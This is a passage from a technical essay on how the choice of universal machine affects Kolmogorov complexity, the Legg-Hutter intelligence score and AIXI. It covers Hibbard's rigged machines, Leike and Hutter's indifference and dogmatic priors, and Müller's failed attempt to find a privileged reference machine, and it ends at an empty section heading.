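Replacing 2^-K with m in the Legg-Hutter score therefore has the same kind of effect as changing the machine. However, the values of m can differ in kind between universal machines and machines that are only optimal. Bauwens and colleagues report an observation by the logician Joseph Miller that on a universal prefix-free machine, every m(x) is a random number in the same sense as Ω, whereas some optimal machines make every m(x) a power of 2. The theorem also depends on using prefix-free machines. *The coding theorem* notes that for plain complexity it holds only up to a logarithmic error.

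### Where the coding theorem fails for sequences

A reviewer of Soares's post relayed another objection, that the constant bound applies to finite strings but not to predictions about infinite sequences. The objection is correct. Predicting sequences calls for monotone machines, which read their program and write their output one bit at a time, possibly forever, without deleting anything. The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x if coin tosses supply the program.

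These measures treat a string as the beginning of a longer sequence. One short program prints zeros forever, so Km of n zeros stays below a fixed limit for every n, while K of n zeros grows because the program must also specify where to stop.

Levin conjectured that Km(x) and −log M(x) agree up to a constant, as K and −log m do. Peter Gács refuted this in 1983. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* reports that Km(x) is at least −log M(x), up to a constant, and exceeds it by at most about 2 log Km(x). The difference is still larger than any given constant for infinitely many strings.

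The proof of the coding theorem fails for sequences because their code words must be nested. Any program for 0110 is also a program for 011, since its output begins with both. When the estimated probability of one continuation rises late in the procedure, the code space next to the relevant code word may already be assigned to another continuation. For strings that don't need this nesting, the procedure can use free code space anywhere.

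The failure occurs only on unusual strings. If a computable random source generates a sequence, then with probability 1 the difference stays bounded along the whole sequence, though the bound may depend on the sequence. The failure does not affect the weights in the Legg-Hutter score, because they use the prefix complexity of an environment's number, which is a finite string. It matters when 2^-Km replaces Solomonoff's prior in prediction. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a forum post from November 2025, avoids the issue by presenting the theory of prediction without program-length complexity.

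For Solomonoff's prior too, requiring a universal machine is stricter than requiring the corresponding form of optimality, and here the stricter requirement does rule out some priors. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, calls a prior universal if it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability given by any other prior that a computer can approximate from below. Any two universal priors therefore agree up to a constant factor, but some of them do not come from any universal monotone machine. On such a machine, some programs stop producing output early, so the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to less than 1. A universal prior can instead match a fair coin exactly for the first few bits, so the probabilities at each of those lengths add up to exactly 1.

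### Adding a charge for running time

K ignores how long a program takes. Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log t

where p is a program that outputs x and t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. A program of 100 bits that runs for 2^40 steps gives a total of 140.

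Suppose machine V can simulate machine U by adding a fixed translation prefix to each program, but runs more slowly. The prefix adds a constant to the program's length, and the slowdown increases the logarithm of its running time. If each step on U takes eight steps on V, the logarithm rises by 3 for every program. If a program that takes t steps on U takes t log t steps on V, the logarithm rises by log log t, and if it takes t^2 steps, the logarithm doubles. The table leaves out the prefix.

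| Steps on V for t steps on U | Bits added to Kt | If t = 2^20 | If t = 2^1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8t | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| t log t | log log t | 4.3 | 10 |
| t^2 | log t | 20 | 1,000 |

Kt therefore agrees up to a constant on two machines if each can simulate the other with a fixed prefix and a constant-factor slowdown. If simulating t steps takes t log t steps, the bound on the difference grows, but so slowly that it hardly matters in practice. If it takes t^2 steps, the bound grows as fast as log t. These are upper bounds, since V may have a faster program for the same output.

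Quadratic slowdowns occur between ordinary designs. Bauwens and colleagues cite the textbook result that a one-tape Turing machine needs on the order of n^2 steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same in both directions, because it has to keep moving between the two ends. With a second tape, it can copy the string and compare the copy with the original in about 3n steps.

Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, argues that physics allows computers that are additively efficient. Such a computer can imitate every other computer in a given setting, and the extra resources it needs never exceed a constant, however long the task. The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch. A machine that can build any other machine can build the one it would otherwise imitate step by step, give it the input and let it run. The only extra resources are those used in the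 construction, which happens once.

Dewey turns this into a theorem with two conditions. First, resource use must be subadditive, meaning that a whole process never uses more than the sum of its parts. Time and memory satisfy this, but a measure that counts each additional unit more heavily than the last does not. Second, some machine must be able to build every other machine in the setting and pass it the input, using an amount of resources that does not depend on the input. The total resource use is then at most that of the construction plus that of the original computation.

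Additive efficiency is a stronger condition than necessary for Kt to agree up to a constant. If construction takes b steps, the time rises from t to t + b, and its logarithm rises by at most log(1 + b). The building instructions add a fixed number of bits to the program. The extra time matters less for longer computations. With b = 2^40, it adds almost nothing to Kt for a program that runs for 2^60 steps, but about 30 bits for one that runs for 2^10 steps.

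The theorem is sound, but it compares only computers within one setting. Dewey proves that additively efficient computers exist among the programs for a particular small Turing machine by giving a program that writes any other program onto the tape and then starts it. These programs all run on the same hardware and cannot add a second tape, so the result does not narrow the gap between one-tape and two-tape machines.

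The physical version avoids this problem because all real computers belong to the same universe, but it depends on whether a machine that builds all the others is possible. Dewey argues that such a machine is plausible but does not prove it. He acknowledges that conservation laws and the build-up of waste heat may put some machines out of reach, and he settles for a constructor that could build anything humanity could ever build. This is a reasonable conjecture about the distant future, since people already use machines to build most machines. It does not help with present computers, which Dewey says are not flexible enough and still differ in efficiency by up to a polynomial, such as t^2.

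### What holds in the limit

Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so only finitely many strings have a complexity below that number. Complexity therefore grows without limit along any infinite sequence of different strings. If K_U and K_V differ by at most a constant c, the ratio K_U(x)/K_V(x) differs from 1 by at most c/K_V(x), so the ratio tends to 1 along any such sequence.

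The approach can be slow, because a very long string, such as one of 10^100 zeros, may be simple. Gács notes that the lowest complexity among numbers greater than n tends to infinity extremely slowly as n grows.

Two measures can have a ratio that tends to 1 without agreeing up to a constant. K(x)/C(x) also tends to 1, because the gap between prefix and plain complexity is logarithmic and becomes negligible in proportion. But the relative sizes of the weights 2^-K depend on differences in complexity. Complexities of 1,000,000 and 1,000,020 bits have a ratio very close to 1, yet the second weight is about a million times smaller than the first.

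The difference between a string's complexities on two optimal machines is bounded, but it need not converge as strings get longer. Bauwens and colleagues note that plain complexity takes only even values on some universal machines and only odd values on others. The even-length machine described above is optimal, so some universal machine gives the same complexities. The odd version adds 1 to the front of each even-length program for U and 01 to the front of each odd-length one. A string with complexity 100 on U has complexity 102 on the even machine and 101 on the odd one, while a string with complexity 101 on U has 102 and 103. The two new machines therefore never give a string the same complexity, and if both even and odd complexities keep occurring on U, the even machine's value minus the odd machine's keeps switching between +1 and −1.

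Some properties more serious than parity also depend on the machine. Bauwens and colleagues cite a theorem by Muchnik and Positselsky about the set of all true statements of the form "K(x) is at most k". On some universal prefix-free machines, but not on others, anyone with access to this set could determine whether any given program halts by looking up a list of statements fixed in advance.

As with the rival explanations in the C-Test, two strings are guaranteed to keep their order under another measure only if their complexities differ by more than 2c. The even and odd machines show that a gap of exactly 2c is not enough. The complexities they assign to the same string never differ by more than 1, so c is 1. Two strings with complexities of 101 and 103 on the odd machine are 2 bits apart, but both have a complexity of 102 on the even one.

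This guarantee holds only when both machines are fixed in advance. Gács observes that every string has a plain complexity of 0 on some optimal machine, which prints that string when its program is empty. Which of two different strings is simpler therefore depends on the choice of optimal machine.

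## The case that the scores are subjective

The factor 2^c only limits how far an agent's scores on two machines can differ. Several proofs show that the actual differences are not always much smaller than this limit, even when comparing agents of very different ability. They construct universal machines on which the score is almost unrelated to general ability.

### One environment can decide almost everything

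The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved in 2009 that a suitable machine can make any single environment decide the score. For any environment μ and any margin ε, however small, there is a universal machine on which every agent π satisfies

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

The construction starts with a prefix-free universal machine U and a whole number n large enough that 2^-n < ε. The new machine computes μ when its program is the single bit 1. When its input starts with n + 1 zeros, it runs the remaining bits as a program on U. On any other input, it runs forever without output. The new machine can still do everything that U can, with n + 1 extra bits at the start of each of U's programs.

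On this machine μ has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of 1/2. Every other environment's program has grown by n + 1 bits, so the other weights add up to at most 2^-(n+1). An agent's score is therefore half its value in μ, plus less than ε from all the other environments. The halving affects all agents equally. A weight above 1/2 would require an empty program for μ, which would be the beginning of every other program.

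Suppose ε is 0.001, so that n can be 10, and let μ be chess against a fixed opponent. If Deep Blue earns 0.9 there and the table-keeping learner earns nothing, Deep Blue scores at least 0.45 and the learner less than 0.001. Legg and Hutter expected the learner to score higher. Yet the new machine makes every other environment at most 11 bits more complex than it was on U.

Legg and Hutter had raised a limit on the reference machine as a possibility. Hibbard concludes that the measure can't do without one.

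### Equal weights do not help

Another way to avoid favouring one environment is to give them all the same weight, which is possible only if the list is finite. In a longer version of the paper, dated December 2008, Hibbard replaces the computable environments with finite state machines. Each has a fixed number of internal states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. All machines with the same number of states get the same weight, and no machine ever returns to an earlier state. Hibbard proves that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 if those rewards are 0 and 1.

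The proof pairs up environments. For any state and action, each environment that gives a reward of 0 at that point has a counterpart that gives 1 there and is otherwise identical. The agent acts the same way in both until it reaches that state, because nothing before it differs, and it never returns to use what it has learned. Across the whole class, an agent therefore receives 0 and 1 equally often in each round, whatever its policy. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem that Wolpert and Macready proved for optimization algorithms in 1997.

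Hibbard defends the ban on repeated states by arguing that the physical universe satisfies it. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, which would make it a finite state machine, and the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning exactly to an earlier state. The assumption about weights is harder to accept. If all such machines are equally likely, the past carries no information about the future and intelligence is useless. A measure of intelligence has to give more weight to environments that an agent can learn, so it can't be neutral between environments.

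Hibbard proposes measuring program length in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, and representing actions and observations as numbers. In many short programs of this kind, a small change in the action causes only a small change in the result, so an agent can learn from situations that are similar but not identical. Hibbard intends this choice to give more weight to environments that resemble the physical world.

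Hibbard's longer version adds a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a one-bit program from dominating the score. The maximum makes the list of environments finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as complexity grows and could even increase. Hibbard thinks there is a case for increasing them, because each program in this measure is a test question for the agent, and longer programs are harder questions.

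These restrictions exclude Hibbard's rigged machine but leave the choice of language open. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) mentions another possible criterion, choosing the machine with the fewest states, which is close to Legg and Hutter's suggestion. He also concedes in the earlier paper that any definition of intelligence depends on intuitions people have developed by using their minds in the physical world. On his account, the score therefore depends on a prior belief about what the world is like.

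### The mixing lemma

Leike and Hutter extend the criticism from the score to AIXI itself. They rely mainly on a lemma about mixing priors. If we multiply all the weights in a universal prior by a positive fraction q, then add q' to the weight of any environment ρ, where q + q' is at most 1, the result is still a universal prior. This is because every environment keeps a positive weight and the total is still at most 1. The lemma also requires that a computer can approximate the original weights from below and that q and q' are rational, so that a computer can approximate the new weights too.

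With q = 0.001 and q' = 0.999, a single environment gets at least 99.9% of the weight. Suppose that in this environment, starting with "up" leads to full reward in every round, which Leike and Hutter call heaven, and starting with any other action leads to no reward in any round, which they call hell. An agent then scores more than 0.999 if it starts with "up" and less than 0.001 if it doesn't. Its later actions can change its score by at most 0.001.

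The lemma can exceed Hibbard's limit of 1/2 because its weights don't have to equal 2^-K. A machine can produce such weights if the score counts all the programs for an environment instead of only the shortest. Hibbard mentions a variant of his machine on which the inputs 01, 001 and so on, up to n zeros followed by a 1, also compute μ. Random coin tosses then produce μ with a probability of at least 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which is close to 1 when n is large.

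With the lemma, a critic can also reverse any single comparison between two deterministic agents that act differently at some point. One environment reproduces the history up to where their actions first differ, then sends one agent to heaven and the other to hell. A second environment does the opposite. Putting enough weight on either environment gives the agent it favors the higher score. Leike and Hutter use such environments to prove that no policy is at least as good as another in every environment and better in some.

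### A prior that makes all actions equal

The indifference prior applies to agents with a lifetime of m rounds. Suppose there are two possible actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter modify a universal machine so that it reads the first m bits of each program as a list of switches, one per round. If the switch for a round is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. The rest of the program describes the environment as before. Each old program therefore becomes 2^m new ones of equal length, one for every list of switches.

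If m is 1 and an environment rewards only action 1, the new machine has two equally long programs for it. One rewards action 1 and the other rewards action 0, so both actions have an expected reward of 1/2. In a longer lifetime, an agent may be able to work out the earlier switches from their effects, but the next switch is independent of them. Whatever the agent chooses next, the environment is equally likely to receive 0 or 1.

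All policies therefore have the same score, so AIXI's choice of action depends only on its rule for breaking ties. For more than two actions, Leike and Hutter arrange the actions in a circle, and the machine shifts the agent's choice around the circle by the number of places the program specifies.

Hibbard had considered building a universal machine on which all agents score nearly the same. This was difficult because many of his finite state machines behave identically, and the Legg-Hutter score counts each behaviour only once. The indifference prior avoids this problem, but it has to be tailored to the agent's lifetime. For a lifetime of 1,000 rounds, every program on the machine is more than 1,000 bits long. If the agent continues past 1,000 rounds, the machine no longer scrambles the agent's later actions, and the proof fails.

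### The dogmatic prior

Suppose someone wants AIXI to follow a particular computable policy π, such as always pulling the left of two levers. Putting most of the prior weight on an environment that pays the full reward of 1 as long as the agent follows π would not work for long. The first reward below 1 would prove that AIXI was not in that environment, and Bayes' rule would reduce that environment's weight to zero.

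The dogmatic prior uses a threat that AIXI cannot disprove while it obeys. Let ξ be the mixture of all environments under an ordinary universal prior. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows a policy π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, which the mixing lemma permits.

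For ε = 0.01 the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, or about 0.9901 and 0.0099 as shares of their total. While the agent follows π, both environments give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule never changes the shares. Let v be the expected value of continuing to follow π in ξ. This value is the same in ν, which copies ξ.

| Environment | Share of AIXI's belief | Value of following π | Value of deviating |
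|---|---|---|---|
| ν | 0.9901 | v | 0 |
| ξ | 0.0099 | v | at most 1 |
| Weighted average | | v | at most 0.0099 |

Deviating is worth at most about 0.0099, even if it would earn the maximum reward under ξ. If v is greater than 0.01, following π is worth more than 0.01, so it is the only optimal choice. In general, deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

Suppose the left lever's true average reward is 0.05 per round and the right lever's is 0.9. If AIXI's estimate for the left lever always stays above 0.01, AIXI pulls that lever forever. It may learn exactly how the left lever works, but it never tries the right one, whose average reward is 18 times as high. AIXI can abandon π only if the reward it expects from π falls close to zero, and a smaller ε lowers this threshold.

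A much weaker threat is enough to keep AIXI following a good policy. If ν and ξ have equal weights, deviating is worth at most 1/2, so AIXI will stick to any policy it expects to be worth more than 1/2.

*Universal Intelligence* allows only computable environments. The original proof needs a larger class, because ν simulates a mixture that no computer can calculate exactly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version that does not need the larger class. It pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives no reward once the agent deviates, then moves most of each environment's weight to its twin. If the environment and π are computable, so is the twin.

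### What this does to the scores

The dogmatic prior works only while π's expected value is high enough, but Leike and Hutter can choose ε to ensure this for as many rounds as they like. Only finitely many histories are possible in the first k rounds, and π has a positive expected value after each of them. If ε is below the smallest of these values, AIXI follows π for all k rounds. With discounting, the remaining rounds hardly matter when k is large. For example, if each round's reward counts half as much as the previous one's, everything after round 20 makes up less than a millionth of the total weight. The dogmatic prior can therefore make AIXI earn almost exactly what π earns in every environment.

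The first consequence is that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum. For a given measure Υ, the lowest possible score belongs to an agent that plans like AIXI but tries to minimise reward. This score is above 0 because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does. The agent is uncomputable, but a lookup table of its actions in the first k rounds scores almost as low if k is large enough. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that lookup table also scores almost as low, although it has the highest possible score under the measure based on its own prior.

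One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose a measure that gives it a score near zero. Suppose AIXI's first action is "up". Leike and Hutter take an environment that never gives any reward if the first action is "up" and always gives full reward otherwise, and assign it a weight of 1 − ε. AIXI then scores at most ε, while any agent that starts with another action scores at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and the other agents at least 0.99. The environment is computable even though AIXI is not, because it only needs to contain AIXI's first action. The proof uses no other fact about AIXI, so the same construction works against any agent whose first action is known. Hibbard described a similar case in 2008, in which an environment contains a table of AIXI's behaviour in the first n rounds and rewards a rival instead.

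Finally, any computable policy can score close to the maximum if the measure is built from that policy's dogmatic prior. One such policy is "do nothing", which always sends the same blank action. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for "do nothing" has the highest score, but it earns almost the same reward as "do nothing" in every environment, so "do nothing" scores within ε of the maximum.

The maximum score on this measure may itself be low, because the dogmatic prior mainly lowers the scores of the alternatives to "do nothing". But the mixing lemma also allows a weight of 0.99 for an environment that gives full reward for as long as the agent does nothing, and "do nothing" then scores at least 0.99. This reward scheme failed to control AIXI because AIXI would notice the first missing reward, but a measure's weights don't change with evidence.

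### Are the bad machines too contrived to matter?

These results come close to showing that the choice of universal prior can make the score anything. For every computable policy and every margin, some universal prior puts the policy's score within that margin of the maximum. This refutes the idea that any universal machine is an acceptable choice. But the results show only that bad machines exist, not that they are common, that every machine is bad, or that the ranking on any familiar machine is unreasonable.

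They are also compatible with AIXI's optimality, because AIXI is optimal only relative to its own prior. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

No accepted definition of a natural machine excludes these machines, although one could object that nobody would choose them. One has no short programs, and another has a particular policy and its punishment built in, whereas a language like Python has no command that sends agents to hell for disobeying a favoured policy. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural. But rejecting every machine that ranks "do nothing" near the top would be circular, because the measure is supposed to determine which agents are intelligent.

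Limiting the size of the machine would exclude a dogmatic prior for a policy with a long description, but not necessarily one for "do nothing", whose description is so short that building it in adds few bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses a result closely related to the mixing lemma to show that any class of machines especially suitable for induction must exclude machines that give arbitrary weights to other machines or mixtures. This requirement narrows the search for a suitable class but does not identify one.

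A bad machine may not even be recognisable from its complexity values. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a "Gödel prior" that disables AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI. AIXItl runs only programs that it can prove never overestimate their reward. The modified machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic while it runs. If it ever found one, it would make every program estimate its reward as 2, although the maximum is 1.

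If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine gives the same outputs as the original. But Gödel's theorem implies that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't rule out the false promises and approves no programs. The Legg-Hutter score doesn't change, because every program length stays the same. So a method for approximating AIXI can depend on how someone describes the machine, even when the complexities do not.

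I think the reply about contrived machines successfully defends particular scores. Someone who calculates Υ on a plain, compact machine chosen without any agent in mind has no special reason to worry about a dogmatic prior. But the reply does not show that the score is objective in any sense stronger than following an agreed convention, because we have to judge whether a machine is plain by standards from outside the theory.

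### Why prediction escapes

Sequence prediction also starts from a universal prior, but the predictor's guesses don't affect the data it receives. Enough data can therefore outweigh a misleading prior, as in the earlier example of the coin that always lands heads.

With the dogmatic prior for ε = 0.01, by contrast, the odds of ν against ξ start at 100 to 1 and stay there, because the two environments differ only in what happens after a deviation, and AIXI never deviates. A single pull of the right lever would refute ν if it brought any reward, but AIXI does not pull it because it expects to lose all future reward.

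AIXI makes no detectable mistake in the meantime. Leike and Hutter note that while AIXI follows a policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. Its errors concern actions it doesn't take, and unless it explores, it never sees the evidence that would correct them. In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still used the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how a universal prior can stop AIXI from learning to act optimally.

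AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor differ even when the agent's task is to predict. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π receives an average reward of 1/3, while an agent that guesses at random receives 1/2. Solomonoff's predictor would make only finitely many errors on a computable sequence, because nothing would prevent it from changing its guesses.

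*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* points out that the limit on a predictor's errors can be arbitrarily large for any particular sequence. A bad machine can therefore still delay a predictor for a very long time, while AIXI may never recover from one.

AIXI can stop exploring under any universal prior, not only one designed to make it stop. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents a proof of this by Laurent Orseau. In his example, one action gives a reward of 1/2 in every round, and the other starts a long detour with no reward. After enough detours, AIXI stops taking them. If the environment later changes so that the detour leads to a reward of 1 in every round, AIXI never finds out and keeps receiving 1/2. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

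The dogmatic prior depends on a threat of permanent punishment, so Leike and Hutter mention an exception for a class of environments in which the agent can always return to any earlier situation. An agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes learns to act optimally in these environments, because it can recover from failed experiments. In the full class of computable environments, extra exploration can reduce the prior's influence on an agent, but it doesn't change the weights in Υ.

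## The search for a privileged machine

Nobody would choose a machine with a dogmatic prior except to rig the score. One might conclude that some universal machines are natural and that we can set the rest aside. The forum commenter dxu argues that we can rule out encodings no physical being could ever implement, and that virtually all the remaining ones agree about which goals are natural.

The comment gives no proof, and physical limits exclude fewer machines than it implies. A machine with a million random bits built in would fit on any phone, since a million bits is 125 kilobytes. A machine with a dogmatic prior for "do nothing" needs far less space. To exclude such machines, we need a test that distinguishes them from natural ones.

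### Letting the machines rank one another

Müller makes the most ambitious attempt at such a test in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. The paper starts with two universal machines, U_nice and U_bad. U_nice is simple and ordinary. U_bad prints a fixed string s, the result of a million coin tosses, when its program is 0, and runs the remaining bits on U_nice when its program starts with 1. If coin tosses supply the program, U_nice prints s with a probability of about 2^-1,000,000, and U_bad prints it with a probability of more than 1/2. Algorithmic information theory gives no reason to prefer either machine.

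But U_bad is much harder to imitate than U_nice. U_bad can imitate U_nice with one extra bit of input, whereas U_nice can imitate U_bad only if its input includes s, which takes about a million bits. Müller's idea is that contrived machines should generally be hard to imitate, because the imitator has to be given whatever their designer built in.

To turn this into a ranking, Müller uses a random walk from machine to machine. Once a machine has read part of its input, it acts as a new machine whose programs are the possible continuations of that input. For example, once U_bad has read a 1, it is U_nice. The walk can start at any universal machine. At each step, a coin toss determines the next input bit, and the walk moves to the machine that results from reading it. If that machine would no longer be universal, the walk uses the other bit instead, since at least one of the two bits always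 leads to a universal machine.

If U can imitate V with a translation prefix of n bits, the walk gets from U to V in n steps with a probability of at least 2^-n, so shorter prefixes make a machine easier to reach. From U_bad, the walk has to go straight to U_nice, because reading a 0 leaves a machine that can only print s. It returns to U_bad only if roughly a million coin tosses all come out exactly right.

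Müller hoped that the walk would settle down, spending a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started. Such a set of shares is a stationary distribution. If w(U) is the share of machine U, and P(V→U) is the chance that a step from V leads to U, the shares have to satisfy

w(U) = Σ P(V→U) w(V)

where the sum runs over all universal machines V. In words, one more step leaves every share unchanged. The shares would rank the machines without anyone having to choose one first. They would also give each string a single probability, the average of its probabilities on all the machines, weighted by the shares. The negative logarithm of that average would be a complexity that did not depend on a reference machine.

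### Why the walk never settles down

Müller proves that the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. The proof uses a machine M1 that divides its input into blocks of 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on. If a block is all zeros, M1 runs the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine U. Otherwise it goes on to the next block. M1 becomes a machine called M2 after a first block that is not all zeros, M2 becomes M3 after the next such block, and so on. All these machines are universal, because enough zeros always lead to U. They are all different, because M_i prints i − 1 ones when it receives no input.

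The walk moves from M_i to M_(i+1) unless the next i coin tosses all give zero, which has a probability of 2^-i. The chance that it never leaves the sequence is therefore

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

So in more than a quarter of cases, a walk that starts at M1 never returns to it. Every universal machine can imitate every other, so a walk that starts elsewhere can also reach M1 and then never return. In the long run, the share of time spent at each machine tends to zero, and shares that are all zero cannot add up to 1. Müller compares M1 to a computer virus because it mostly turns into slightly modified copies of itself.

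This proof depends on one peculiar family of machines. Müller's other proof is more general and uses relabelling. A relabelling is a computable rule that exchanges output strings one for one, such as swapping every 0 and 1. If we relabel the outputs of all the machines, the walk keeps the same structure, because each input bit still leads between the same machines, apart from their new labels. If the walk had a stationary distribution, it would be unique, so each machine would have the same share as all its relabelled versions.

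The same holds for strings. In this part of the theory, the probability of a string is the total share of the machines that print it when they receive no further input. One relabelling swaps the random string s with a string of a million zeros and leaves every other string unchanged, so the two would have to be equally probable. Since we can swap any two strings, all strings would have the same probability. There are infinitely many strings, so that probability would have to be zero, which is impossible because some universal machines print strings without further input.

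Müller concludes, much more broadly, that every attempt to remove the additive constants from complexity must fail. His example is a box of gas. To measure the complexity of the gas's exact state, we must first write that state as a string, and we can list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Any two such encodings differ by a relabelling, and the string's complexity can change with the encoding even though the gas is the same.

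Müller's theorem still allows a ranking that favours simple relabellings over complicated ones. Changing the order of positions and velocities takes a short program, so it can change the complexity by only a small number of bits, whereas swapping a million zeros with s requires a program that contains s. The theorem rules out any ranking that treats these two relabellings alike, but a ranking that favours the first is hard to justify without already having a measure of simplicity.

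### Smaller sets of machines

The walk can settle down if we restrict it to a suitable set of machines, and Müller gives an infinite example. We choose a universal machine U and a short reset word, such as 01, and modify every computer so that it restarts as U whenever the reset word occurs in its input. The walk then keeps returning to the modified U. From any machine in the set, the next two bits are 01 with probability at least 1/4, so the modified U has a share of at least 1/4.

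Restricted sets have some of the properties Müller was looking for. If a set has a stationary distribution and contains, for every machine, the version that swaps 0 and 1 in its output, then complementary strings such as 10111 and 01000 have the same probability. Any single machine might arbitrarily favour one of them, but averaging over the set removes this bias. Under further conditions, the string probabilities also equal a weighted average over machines, which is what Müller originally wanted.

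But someone has to choose the set, and the example shows how much can depend on that choice. U only has to be universal and able to imitate every computer with a prefix that does not contain the reset word. If U_nice meets this requirement for the word 01, so does U_bad, because it only adds a 1 to the front of each prefix. If U_bad is the chosen machine, the modified U_bad, which prints s after reading a single 0, has a share of at least 1/4. By Müller's bounds, the random million-bit string s then has a probability of at least 1/8.

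We also cannot single out one best set of machines. Müller proves that if a set has a stationary distribution, so does the set obtained by relabelling all the machines' outputs, with the probabilities relabelled in the same way. Every candidate therefore has alternatives that are just as good by this standard. Leike and Hutter call Müller's attempt to find a privileged machine "remarkable but unsuccessful".

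### Can a different walk do better?

Participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, took up Müller's idea while looking for a way to assign probabilities to logical statements. One of them objected that the walk gives low shares to machines that are hard to imitate, but doesn't lower the shares of machines that are bad at imitating others. M_i is a very bad imitator when i is large, because it needs i zeros before it can run U. Some natural changes to the transition probabilities take this into account, and the virus example no longer works under them.

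Two participants then proved that no change of this kind can make the method work. If a walk between universal prefix-free machines has positive transition probabilities that stay the same when the outputs are relabelled, it has no stationary distribution and is not even certain to return to the machine where it started. This rules out a walk that always returns but takes infinitely long on average, a possibility that Müller's symmetry argument had left open. Such a walk would still have fixed the ratio between any two machines' shares, which is enough to rank them.

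One commenter soon objected that the proviso about relabelling was too strong, because we shouldn't expect the world to look the same from a needlessly complicated machine. The commenter suggested giving each relabelling a weight and requiring the symmetry to hold only on average. The weights and the transition probabilities would have to determine each other, and the commenter did not know how to derive the weights from the walk.

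The problem becomes easy if we abandon the symmetry. If the walk jumps back to one chosen machine with a probability of 1/2 at every step, it settles into a stable distribution, and the share of any other machine depends on how many bits the chosen machine needs to imitate it. But this answer is worthless for finding a privileged machine, because it is a version of ordinary complexity with the chosen machine as the reference machine.

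Another option is to keep the symmetry and give up the requirement that the shares add up to 1. Suppose machine M needs a bits to imitate M′, and M′ needs b bits to imitate M. We can give the pair a closeness of 2^-(a+b) and rank each machine by its total closeness to all machines, including itself. Each machine's rank is finite, although the ranks of all machines add up to infinity. But a machine can get close to the highest possible rank by being good at imitating variants of itself, each of which can imitate the original with at most two bits. A machine can therefore rank high without being generally useful. This ranking is also only one of many that the same walk leaves unchanged.

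The commenters also considered machines that produce no output and only stop or run forever, since relabelling outputs can't affect them. If machines that behave alike on a large finite part of their inputs must have similar shares, there is again no suitable distribution, because infinitely many machines match any finite sample of behaviour. This may be the wrong notion of similarity, since a complicated change to a simple machine may not show up in such a sample. Whether another notion would work is an open question.

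### Short translations in both directions

A more modest approach is to start with a machine U that seems natural and accept any other machine that is close to it. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that U and the new machine each be able to simulate the other with a short translation prefix. This should limit how much bias anyone can introduce by giving short programs to strange and complicated environments.

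Leike and Hutter test the idea on the machines that define the indifference prior, for a lifetime of m rounds, and the dogmatic prior, which punishes AIXI for deviating from a policy π. Their upper bounds on the translation lengths are as follows.

| Contrived machine | Bits U needs to imitate it | Bits it needs to imitate U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log2 ε, rounded up |

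K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and O(1) stands for a constant. The number ε is the reward below which AIXI may abandon π.

The requirement in the second direction matters for the indifference prior. With a lifetime of a million rounds, simulating the contrived machine on U takes about 30 bits to specify m, in addition to K(U) and the constant. Simulating U on the contrived machine takes about a million bits, and this can't be shortened much, because every program on the contrived machine has more than m bits. A limit of a few thousand bits in both directions would exclude this machine, although a limit in the first direction alone might not.

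The dogmatic prior can stay within the limit in both directions. In the first, K(π) is small if π is "do nothing", and a round value of ε such as 0.01 adds little. In the second, ε = 0.01 takes 7 bits, and even a threshold of about one in a million, which makes AIXI follow π in almost any circumstances, takes only 20. Tightening the limit in the second direction to one or two bits doesn't solve the problem, because it would still permit ε = 1/2, and AIXI then follows π whenever it expects more than half the maximum reward.

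Requiring short translations, like limiting the machine's size, rules out dogmatic priors for policies with long descriptions but not for simple policies.

The approach also needs a reference machine to start from, and Leike and Hutter object that it only shifts the choice to that machine. This is especially clear when the test requires short translations in both directions, because closeness is then mutual. The dogmatic machine for "do nothing" passes when we start with U, so U also passes when we start with the dogmatic machine. The test can group machines that are close to each other, but it doesn't determine which of them should be the reference.

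### The universe as the reference machine

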